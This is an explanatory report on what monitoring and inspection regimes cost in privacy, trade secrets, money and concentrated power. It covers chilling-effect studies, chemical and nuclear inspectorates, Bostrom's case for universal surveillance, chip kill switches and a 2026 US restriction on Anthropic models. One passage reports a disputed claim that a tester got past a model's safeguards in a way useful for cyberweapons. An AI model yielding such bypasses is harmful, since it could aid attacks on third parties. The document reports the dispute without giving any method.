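Finally, the overseers can see only this one database. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden alleged that the National Security Agency had separate access to SWIFT's network. The EU asked the United States for assurances, and in 2022 the reviewers asked whether those assurances still held. According to the main text of the Commission's report, the Treasury replied that no American department or agency had collected SWIFT's European data outside the agreement. In its written answer, printed in an annex, the Treasury said this only about itself, though it added that the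 United States had kept all its commitments under the agreement. Officials may have given the broader assurance in person, but the overseers could not check either version.

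## What monitoring costs in privacy, secrets and money

Even a monitoring system that never leaks has downsides. The people it monitors lose some privacy and may change what they read or say. Companies and governments have to let outsiders near their secrets. Taxpayers fund the inspectors, while the firms under inspection pay for their own staff's time and pass some of the expense on to customers.

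### Reading less about terrorism

Lawyers and social scientists call it a chilling effect when people give up something lawful because somebody might be watching. It is hard to measure because there is no record of the articles people decided not to open. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about American internet surveillance, which gave researchers a date when awareness of that surveillance suddenly rose. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney used that date to study Wikipedia, and he looks back on the work in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*.

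Penney chose 48 English articles that matched terrorism-related terms on a US government list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". They drew about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19 per cent, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards. Because a simple average ignores trends, Penney also fitted one line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. Excluding the article on Hamas, whose traffic jumped during two wars in Gaza, views dropped immediately by just under 25 per cent. Monthly views had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the drop and fell by about 26,000 a month after it.

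Fear of surveillance can't explain all of this, because traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 per cent in the same month. Comparisons with other subjects are mixed. Traffic to articles on infrastructure, such as bridges, fell by only 2 per cent. In one version of the analysis, traffic to articles on domestic security agencies fell by 19 per cent, which was not statistically significant but was close to the 26 per cent fall for the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles. In a version that allowed for each month's traffic tending to resemble the last, the two figures were 7 and 25 per cent.

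The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have sent readers to articles about terrorism just before the disclosures, which would exaggerate the drop. Another study found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by only about 5 per cent, and a study of Microsoft's search engine found that changes in behaviour faded quickly. Some readers probably stayed away, but a quarter is too high an estimate.

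### Informers in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, or nearly 1 per cent of the population. They kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) studies how this surveillance affected people after the regime ended.

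The study compared neighbouring counties on either side of a Stasi district border. Berlin made nearly all decisions in East Germany, but each Stasi district office chose its own surveillance strategy, so two such counties could be alike in most ways and still have different numbers of informers. Simply comparing counties with many informers to counties with few would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more where people already distrusted the state. To keep purely local reasons for recruiting informers from affecting the result, the study also used only the part of a county's informer density that the average for the rest of its district would predict.

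Most of the outcomes are from a long-running household survey that followed East Germans from 1990, even if they moved. The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in informers, roughly one more for every 700 residents.

| Outcome after reunification | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower, or between 5 and 6 per cent |
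| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

The effect on any one person's trust is small: it would move somebody from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile. But it was still measurable more than a decade after the Stasi closed.

The study's weakest point is that the number of informers is a proxy for everything the Stasi did. The Stasi also blocked careers, kept students out of university and had people arrested, so the study can't separate the harm of being watched from the harm of punishment. Lichter and colleagues found no significant differences between the paired counties in the 1920s and 1930s, but their check had only 102 observations and was too imprecise to rule out moderate differences.

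### Smaller effects in experiments

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden differences because chance decides who is reminded of surveillance. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news articles over six weeks in 2023. Each article had a 70 per cent chance of mentioning the collection of personal data. For example, one control article described a new abortion ban in American states, while the surveillance version described women who deleted period-tracking apps, fearing the data could be used against them.

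After reading the surveillance versions of the articles, participants were 0.17 points less comfortable sharing an opinion online, on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable searching for information fell by 13 per cent, and the odds that they would disclose something personal fell by 23 per cent. Those who happened to receive more of the surveillance articles were not consistently less comfortable overall, so the reactions may have been brief. Some of the discomfort may have come from the particular dangers the articles described, since the articles raised participants' sense of being watched by only 0.04 points.

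In an experiment in Kazakhstan, where expressing a political opinion carries risk, Karpa (2026, *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*) surveyed 5,025 people and reminded some of them that the government might have access to their online activity. The reminder lowered the response rate to sensitive political questions by 3.3 percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among the rest. Everyone surveyed already lived under state surveillance, so the experiment measures the effect of a reminder and probably understates the effect of the surveillance itself.

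Karpa also assured a third group that encryption protected their answers, but the assurance made no detectable difference. If that holds elsewhere, an inspectorate can't undo a chilling effect just by promising confidentiality.

Some studies have found no chilling effect. Festic and colleagues cite a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong that detected no direct effect of the 2020 national security law on what respondents expressed on Facebook. The most worried people may have been too afraid to answer honestly, though the same could be true in Kazakhstan.

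Research on monitoring by AI has so far focused mainly on workplaces and hospitals. Workers tend to accept it more readily when it helps them improve than when it evaluates them, partly because the data can leave out the reasons for what they did. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance* that this loss of context shapes whether people doing paid tasks online comply, change their behaviour or resist. In medicine, *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a study of AI recording in children's emergency care, cites a meta-analysis in which cameras changed behaviour less often than human observers did. That is mildly encouraging for inspectorates that rely on cameras, although a camera may stay in place for years longer than an inspector would.

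### From whole populations to single buildings

These findings apply only partly to facility inspections. Wikipedia's readers did not know what the government might hold against them, whereas staff at an enrichment plant know where the cameras are and what the rule forbids. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models self-censorship as a function of how closely an authority watches, how much dissent it tolerates and how severely it punishes. Nuclear inspectors watch closely, but they have no interest in the staff's opinions, and any penalty usually falls on the state. Under this model, a camera above a fuel pool should have little effect on what the staff say about politics.

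Vague rules are more likely to discourage lawful work. A virologist whose experiments are legal only if their purpose is peaceful may drop a project that would be awkward to explain. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States required background checks and registration for work with dangerous pathogens. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2010 that research on anthrax and Ebola kept growing, with more papers and authors. But each paper cost two to five times as much in research funding as before, and researchers left the field at a higher rate. Some of the extra cost may have come from the surge in funding after the attacks, which paid for laboratories that had not yet published much.

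The East German evidence is most relevant to proposals for whistleblower programmes and staff interviews at AI companies. Colleagues may trust each other less if any of them might report to the inspectors. These proposals differ greatly from the East German system, because everyone would know about the programme and the reports would concern one narrow rule instead of people's private lives. Those differences would disappear if inspectors began to collect gossip about employees' politics or friendships.

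### What an inspector could learn

A chemical inspector only has to know whether a plant makes or diverts a listed chemical, but may also see the plant's raw materials, reactor temperatures or production capacity while finding out. A competitor could use this information to estimate the plant's costs. A sample could also contain traces of a catalyst that took years to develop, which is why the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host limit what inspectors test for.

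A DNA supplier's order book would reveal what its customers are working on. Suppose a drug company orders one human gene in January, forty slightly different antibody genes in April and a large quantity of one of them in September. A rival could infer the disease target, the part of the antibody the company was changing and which version worked. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so the most recent orders are the most valuable to a rival. Records of abandoned projects stay sensitive for longer because no patent discloses them.

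Inspectors at an AI company might interview staff and examine documents, records of training and possibly code, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). They note that governments may see such visits as a threat to privacy and sovereignty, and that tolerance for them will depend partly on how much governments distrust each other.

An AI company's secrets also differ in how easily an inspector could take them. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, so guards can stop an inspector from taking it by confiscating phones and disks. But a better training method might fit in two sentences, which an inspector could remember. Companies therefore have more reason to fear conversations and code reviews than a count of their chips, though the chips' number and location may matter to a military planner.

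### The record of chemical inspections

The chemical industry had the same fears in the 1990s. Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention in the US Senate warned of industrial espionage by foreign inspectors, but the main American chemical trade association had helped to shape the treaty and supported it. Congress added protections that let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbid inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. These provisions protect secrets but weaken verification, because any other member could claim the same exceptions.

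The espionage does not seem to have happened on any large scale. After thousands of inspections, there is no well-known case of an OPCW inspector passing a company's trade secrets to a competitor. The treaty provides for a commission to settle disputes over confidentiality breaches, but no state appears to have brought it a case.

This is good evidence against frequent leaks but weaker evidence against rare ones, because a company may never learn why a rival caught up. If companies noticed and reported one leak in ten, there could have been as many as 30 leaks without a single reported case, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Inspectors also go mostly to plants that make ordinary chemicals, where visits last at most 24 hours, and they would have more to steal at an AI company.

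In 2019 somebody leaked another OPCW secret, an internal engineering assessment of the attack in Douma, Syria. The organisation's investigators concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague with equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. Both cases concerned a political dispute, as did the American eavesdropping in Iraq. Governments with military secrets therefore have more reason for concern than most companies, at least on the public record.

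### What the inspectorates cost

The three large international inspectorates are cheap by the standards of defence spending. These are rounded figures for the mid-2020s:

| Body | Annual budget | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | About €160 million, plus voluntary contributions | Inspections, equipment, laboratories and analysis |
| OPCW | About €85 million | The whole organisation, including inspections and training |
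| Nuclear test-ban organisation | About $130 million | The sensor network, its data centre and preparations for inspections |

Together they cost roughly $400 million a year. The safeguards budget is about €120,000 per facility. Businesses spend about $300 billion a year on money-laundering controls, more than 700 times the combined $400 million. Banks have to check every customer, whereas an inspectorate can concentrate on a limited number of buildings.

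Governments share the cost of funding the inspectorates, with richer countries paying more, but plant operators bear many costs that don't appear in the inspectorates' budgets. They have to measure their material, keep accounts and stop work for some inspections. The clean-up at Japan's Tokai fuel plant cost $100 million, more than half of what the IAEA now spends on safeguards worldwide in a year.

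Published cost estimates for monitoring AI each cover a single component, from under $1 million for a basic chip-location network to $120 billion for replacing 4 million H100 chips with more secure ones. By a rough calculation, inspectors would need 40,000 chips of their own to repeat 1 per cent of everything those 4 million chips did. At $30,000 each, these would cost $1.2 billion before electricity and staff, about three times the combined yearly budget of the three existing inspectorates. Inspectors would need far fewer chips if they checked a fixed number of random records instead.

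Lost computing time could cost a company more than the monitoring equipment. If checks slowed a $3 billion cluster by 5 per cent, the company would lose the use of $150 million worth of chips. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that unrestrained verification could hinder innovation.

### Small firms and laboratories

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs most on small organisations. Suppose a DNA supplier needs £100,000 a year for screening software and an expert to review matches. That comes to 10 pence an order for a supplier with a million orders and £10 an order for one with 10,000. The larger supplier can absorb this, while the smaller one may have to raise its prices or close. Strict screening could therefore leave fewer suppliers, which would be easier to supervise but face less competition.

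Part of the burden on university laboratories is lost time, because a researcher whose order raises an alarm has to gather evidence and wait for an answer. A rule designed around a large American university can therefore delay legitimate work in a poorer country, where the expected paperwork may not exist.

Regulators can exempt small firms from monitoring if the danger depends on quantity. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant that makes ordinary organic chemicals generally has to declare them only if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year. Baker and colleagues likewise propose exempting anyone who uses fewer than thousands of advanced AI chips. A similar exemption would make no sense for DNA, because a small supplier can make the same dangerous gene as a large one. Since screening DNA orders benefits the public, governments could instead pay for it or provide the software free.

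### When watching replaces a ban

Defenders of monitoring argue that the alternative is often a blunter rule rather than complete freedom. Baker and colleagues make this case for AI chips. When they wrote, American export controls on high-end chips covered more than a dozen countries and stopped harmless uses along with military ones. If inspectors could verify how exported chips were used, the United States could allow more sales and still keep the chips from foreign armed forces. Hospitals and universities in those countries would be monitored, but they could buy chips that the controls block.

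Whether monitoring is better than a ban depends on how many offenders it would catch in time. Suppose a ban covers 1,000 buyers, ten of whom would divert chips to a forbidden use. Lifting the ban would be worth $1 million to each of the 990 honest buyers, or $990 million in total. If each undetected diversion does $200 million of damage, monitoring is better as long as it stops just over half of the diversions. If each does $2 billion of damage, monitoring has to stop more than 95 per cent. Monitoring can therefore replace a ban fairly easily when mistakes are tolerable, but it has to be extremely reliable when a single failure could be catastrophic. Methods for checking what AI chips compute are not yet that reliable.

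The American rules on cold medicines show the risk of relying on monitoring too early. Tracking purchases restricted buyers less than requiring a prescription would have, but it seems to have done less to stop methamphetamine laboratories.

Nuclear trade with India is a partial success. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, most suppliers stopped selling it reactors and uranium, which restricted its whole nuclear programme. They lifted the ban in 2008, once India had agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under IAEA safeguards. India could then buy foreign fuel for its power stations, and inspectors could visit reactors they had never seen. But critics pointed out that importing uranium for the inspected reactors let India save its own scarce uranium for the others, which could make plutonium for weapons.

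People also become freer only if the government lifts the old restriction. The Chip Security Act would add checks to chips that companies may already export, so by itself it would increase surveillance without allowing any new sales. It would support the argument only if officials used the better information to approve sales they now refuse.

A government can punish people less harshly without giving them more freedom. If it has many informers, it may need fewer political prisoners because it can discourage dissidents before they act. East Germans who kept quiet for fear of informers stayed out of prison, but they still could not say what they thought.

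## Concentration of power and the case for universal surveillance

Inspectors at a plutonium store or a DNA supplier watch a limited number of buildings and customers. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers whether some future technology could be so easy to misuse that governments would have to watch everyone all the time.

Bostrom begins with a piece of historical luck. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Suppose physicists had instead discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No government could have kept that secret for long or confiscated all the glass. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, and calls a discovery that by default destroys the civilisation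 that makes it a "black ball". His case for surveillance has five steps:

1. Continued research may produce a technology that lets one person or a small group destroy a city, or much more.
2. The knowledge may spread, and the ingredients may be too common for anyone to withdraw them.
3. Among billions of people, some would use the technology even if they were certain to die or go to prison.
4. No defence may be ready in time.
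5. Governments could then prevent a catastrophe only by catching each attacker during the preparations, and to do that they would have to monitor everyone.

Surveillance would have to cover every country, because an attacker could prepare in any country without it. Bostrom writes that if a single release of a disease could kill billions, other states could not accept even one state's refusal, including on privacy grounds. Somebody would therefore need the power to make every state comply. He notes that, for the purposes of this argument, one dominant superpower would be enough.

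Bostrom offers all this as a reason for surveillance but doesn't say whether surveillance is justified overall. He leaves open whether a black ball exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. The less likely a black ball is, the weaker this reason becomes. He says little about the dangers of surveillance and leaves others to weigh the reason against them.

### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

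Bostrom illustrates such monitoring with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI software interprets the video and sound in real time, tracking the wearer's hand movements and identifying nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or dispatch police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI systems monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of other ways a government could use the system.

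He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the whole world could have this system for less than 1 per cent of its economic output. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the bill would have been $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world output measured at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion) and 0.8 per cent of output measured at purchasing power parity (about $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

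Bostrom's claim was therefore true in 2019 only at purchasing power parity. That measure suits the officers' wages, but cameras, chips and data storage cost much the same everywhere, so market exchange rates are probably better for most of the spending. The choice of measure matters less now, because $140 each for about 8.3 billion people is just under 1 per cent of world output of about $120 trillion, even at market rates.

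It is less clear that anyone could run the system for $140 a year, or 1.6 cents an hour, which would have to cover the tag, transmission, storage, AI analysis and staff. Bostrom presents the figure as a price that technology might reach, not as today's cost. He adds that at this price the system would probably save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

### How many people would use such a weapon

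Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon regardless of the consequences, which today would mean more than 8,000 people. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual". His evidence is that groups with such aims exist. Both al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

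One objection is that both groups failed to get them, and that people who want to destroy cities rarely have the skill to do it. When Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, for example, it used a harmless vaccine strain. Such failures are reassuring about present technology, but Bostrom's premise is a technology that would need no skill.

Airline pilots give a rough idea of how often people with an easy means of mass killing use it. Investigators have attributed a handful of airliner crashes since the 1990s to deliberate acts by pilots, including the Germanwings crash of 2015, which killed 150 people. Even if a million people have piloted airliners in that time, the rate is more than one in a million, although airlines screen their pilots. Someone willing to kill 149 other people in a suicide might still not destroy a city, so the comparison supports only the order of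 magnitude.

Reducing the number of potential attackers would help less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, which Bostrom defines as killing 15 per cent of humanity or more than halving world output for over a decade. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of potential attackers moves it by log₁₀ 2, or 0.3 of a step, out of six steps, so the risk falls by

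0.3 / 6 = 5 percentage points.

If the uncertainty covers six tenfold steps, halving the number of potential attackers lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. If it covers only three, the risk falls by about 10 points. These results match Bostrom's own estimate of 5 or 10 per cent. With six steps, lowering the risk by 50 points would require a thousandfold cut in the number of potential attackers.

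Surveillance could also increase the number of would-be destroyers. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of them. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Because of this effect, he wants governments to treat resistance to totalitarianism as a way of reducing catastrophic risk.

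It is believable that surveillance would produce more attackers, but a novel can't show how many more. If surveillance stopped 99 per cent of attackers but produced ten times as many, the number who got through would still fall by 90 per cent. It would take a hundredfold increase to cancel the benefit. However, if a single successful attack were enough to kill billions, a system that missed 1 per cent of several thousand attackers would fail whether or not surveillance had added to their number.

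### Whether defences could replace surveillance

Critics also reply that people could protect themselves instead. Cheap vaccines, good masks and air filters would make an engineered disease less deadly without surveillance. They would also work against natural epidemics, and a government could not use air filters to find its opponents, as it could with surveillance.

Defence is difficult because it has to be in place almost everywhere before an attack, while an attacker has to succeed only once, in one place. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was very fast but would be too slow for a disease that killed billions in a few months. Filters and masks don't have to match a particular germ, so people could install or store them in advance. Nobody knows of a comparable way to protect a city from a nuclear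 explosion.

Bostrom can answer that a black ball is, by definition, a technology against which ordinary defences fail. This keeps the argument valid but makes its first premise harder to establish. It is easy to show that someone might invent a dangerous technology, but much harder to show that it might also have common ingredients, no usable defence and no early signs of an attack.

His own examples don't all meet these conditions. In the one he calls "moderately easy bio-doom", five people with some training work for a year on a disease that could kill billions. They would have to buy equipment, rent a room and order biological material, so screening suppliers and laboratory staff might catch them. A weapon one person could make in a kitchen in an afternoon would leave almost nothing to screen.

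Bostrom himself suggests starting with such narrower measures, including background checks at some laboratories, stricter checks on buyers, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers instead of letting anybody own a machine. He also favours speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, but warns that these measures cover only some of the possible threats.

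Ćirković proposes adding to Bostrom's proposals a map of possible technologies, drawn up in advance so that researchers could see which lines of work lead to something dangerous and avoid them. Engineers forecast some technologies reasonably well, but a good map would also show an attacker where to look. Whoever held it would have to keep parts of it secret, and would gain considerable power over what other scientists may study.

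### A system on standby

Bostrom thinks it might be too late to start building a global surveillance system once a black ball has appeared. The system would take many years to build, whereas a blog post explaining how to misuse a discovery could appear within days of the scientific article reporting it. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused.

He also gives the main objection, which is that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. That risk accumulates, because each new government inherits the key. If the chance of a government abusing the system were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one abuse in 50 years would be

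1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

Bostrom replies that the alternative might be worse, because a careful surveillance project begun in quiet times could forestall a more dangerous one that frightened governments would start in a crisis. He expects that after the destruction of a few major cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, the American government secretly began collecting telephone records in bulk, which is partial evidence for his argument.

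But a careful design does not bind a government that takes over in a crisis. Singapore's police could demand contact-tracing data even though that system had a narrow purpose. A government in a panic would already have the cameras and would only need to change the rules.

Bostrom's argument about cost also weakens the idea of a standby system. The system saves money only if the police use it against ordinary crime, which means it is no longer on standby. If it stays unused, taxpayers pay its full cost without seeing any benefit, and every unsolved murder becomes a reason to switch it on. It would also need regular tests on real people, because nobody could rely on it otherwise.

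As a safeguard, he proposes a form of structured transparency in which several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that works well and also resists some kinds of abuse, but says that how likely this is in practice needs further study. Requiring permission also conflicts with his reason for building the system early. If an attack might follow a discovery within hours, the parties would have to approve searches almost automatically, or the system would respond too late.

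In a note, Bostrom sketches a version of universal surveillance in which ordinary citizens share control. When the software finds something suspicious, it sends an anonymous copy of the video to 100 randomly chosen people, and if at least 10 of them want an investigation, the authorities receive the identifiable version. This would stop a lone official from targeting an enemy, but it would do little to protect unpopular minorities. If a tenth of the population would vote to investigate any follower of a certain religion seen praying, the 100 viewers would include at least 10 such voters about 55 per cent of the time.

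### Power in narrower regimes

An inspectorate for AI or nuclear material would gain power over the companies and states it inspects, even without making people wear cameras. If it visited every leading AI company, it might be the only body that knew how far each had got. A government with influence over its director could learn which rival was ahead without stealing any files. A register of chip locations poses similar risks on a smaller scale. Tech Policy Press warns that tracking chips could reveal where sensitive sites are and give attackers a new way into the hardware.

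Inspectors also gain power from deciding what a rule means in practice. In compute accounting, for example, whether a company looks guilty can depend on the efficiency that inspectors assume. An inspector who wanted to favour one of two rivals could assume a different efficiency for each, and both figures might be scientifically defensible.

Inspectors have the most direct form of power when they can turn off an accused party's chips, because they can then punish the party at the same time as they accuse it. If they can only report a breach, other people have to agree before anything happens to the accused.

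### Chips that somebody else could turn off

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, a model made for the Chinese market, had a "backdoor" that gave outsiders access. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted location tracking in exported chips, and that American experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature.

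Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that allow remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that the chips should not have kill switches either, because hackers and hostile governments would find and use them. He rejected the comparison with features that let people find or erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those.

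The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. It may have had a commercial motive too, because China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia had an even stronger commercial motive to deny the charge, and outsiders can't rule out a hidden function in such a complex chip. The suspicion was reasonable as a worry about the future, because Representative Bill Foster had said in May 2025 that he wanted exported chips to prove their location and to refuse to start without a valid licence.

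A location ping cannot turn off a chip, but location checks and remote shutdown both depend on control software that only the maker can change and the owner can't remove. A Chinese company that accepts this software for location checks has to trust that a later update won't add a way to turn the chip off remotely.

A switch could work in two ways. The chip could shut down on command, but an owner could prevent this by disconnecting it from the internet. Or the chip could need a new digital licence every month and stop working when the licence expires. Disconnecting it wouldn't keep it running, so this design is much more effective against cheating, but it also gives the licence issuer power over every user. If the issuer went bankrupt, suffered a cyberattack or fell out with a country's government, the chips could stop working for hospitals and power companies that depended on them, as well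 as for the intended target.

### The US government's hold over AI releases

A government can also switch off an AI model without touching any chips, by ordering the company that runs it to shut it down. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced AI models before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement.

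Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding any foreign national to access its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities and withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out, people who defend the computer networks of America's partners.

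The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find. The department probably relied on a power to impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. It had used that power before to block chip sales to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls the government's legal authority plausible but doubts that it covers people who only use a model over the internet.

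Outsiders could not settle the dispute because the government had published no standard for how dangerous a model must be before it would be restricted. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and it was already in conflict with Anthropic. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the president had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This does not prove that the June order was a punishment, but a company in Anthropic's position could not tell whether it was.

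Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reported that on 26 June the department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining restrictions four days later. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers and said that the government had asked it to limit the release. The government approved a wider release in July. OpenAI had received no legal order, but it had just seen the department restrict Anthropic's model.

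*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to a president being able to do so alone and in secret. It imagines an administration that gives its own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but under secret rules the public might not find out.

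The White House said it had finished the voluntary AI framework on 1 August, but it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules, while developers of open-source models were mostly left out. This secrecy gives established firms an advantage over new ones, because a company that knows the tests can prepare for them.

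On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the government's AI testing framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government reached an agreement with the group that month but later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It was still withholding them in early November.

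The government may have good reasons to keep some details secret, since a company could use a list of test questions to train its model to pass. That doesn't explain why the government withheld the legal basis or the names of the companies. The secrecy and the sudden ban may also work against American policy abroad. An industry source warned in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that foreign customers will hesitate to buy American AI if they think Washington can turn it off.

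### Limits on the people who hold the switch

The simplest protection is to set narrow limits on what surveillance may be used for. Bostrom's argument supports preventing only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, so it doesn't justify monitoring political opinions or petty crime. Narrow limits also reduce what inspectors need to see. But they protect people only if somebody can enforce them. The June executive order, for example, ruled out compulsory licensing, and ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement.

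Requiring several rivals to agree before a shutdown gives stronger protection. They could each hold part of a split key, so that no single government can act alone. Suppose five governments vote, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of supporting an unjustified shutdown and an 80 per cent chance of supporting a justified one:

| Votes needed | Unjustified shutdown passes | Justified shutdown passes |
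|---|---|---|
| One government decides alone | 20% | 80% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 33% |

A simple majority does better than a single government on both counts. Unanimity nearly eliminates abuse but blocks two out of three justified shutdowns, and it would be useless against a breach by one of the five parties, which could always vote no. The benefit of a majority rule also depends on the parties being rivals who vote independently. If three of the five are allies that always vote together, requiring three votes is no better than leaving the decision to one government.

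Requiring more signatures has the opposite effect when chips stop working unless their licence is renewed. If a treaty requires all five governments to sign each renewal so that they share control, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing. If *k* of *n* signatures are enough for renewal, stopping the chips takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. With five governments and two signatures required, four would have to refuse.

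When one body monitors and another punishes, an accused party has time to answer. IAEA inspectors report to a board of governments, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council, so an inspector with a grudge can't impose sanctions. The separation also causes delay and sometimes deadlock, as when a permanent member of the Council protects an ally. In the Anthropic case, by contrast, the government judged the evidence and imposed the restriction itself, without a hearing.

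Courts and legislatures can do part of this job inside one country. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions on AI models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block a model after an independent assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. An emergency power with a short time limit would fit both proposals. Officials could act within hours but would have to convince a judge within, say, two weeks.

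Publishing the design of monitoring equipment lets outsiders look for hidden functions and mistakes. It doesn't prove that the chip in a particular server matches the published design, so somebody still has to take apart a random sample of chips. A government can also publish its procedures, thresholds and the names of those who decide, while keeping the test questions secret.

Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider powers they might otherwise forget, but their record is mixed. Congress renewed the Section 702 interception programme in 2012, 2018 and 2024, despite the FBI's improper searches. It let the legal authority for collecting telephone records lapse in March 2020, but the National Security Agency had stopped using it about a year earlier. Expiry seems to work best on programmes that no agency still defends. It also leaves the equipment in place. If a law on chip licences expired,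 the chips would still stop working without a renewed licence, unless their designers had made them unlock permanently on that date.

### The first to break the rules

Supporters of strong verification argue that weak verification concentrates power too, because it rewards whoever cheats first. Suppose a treaty freezes the amount of computing power that each country uses to train AI, and one country secretly doubles its own every six months. It will have twice as much as its rivals if inspectors catch it after six months, but 16 times as much if they take two years, and by then it may be strong enough to ignore them.

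A secret lead is also harder to correct than an overbearing inspectorate. Companies can sue an inspectorate, newspapers can investigate it and states can leave the treaty, but none of them can object to a violation they don't know about. This argument is strongest where a lead could quickly become permanent, as it might with AI systems that speed up their own development. It is weak for a treaty on commercial chemical plants, where one cheat would gain little.

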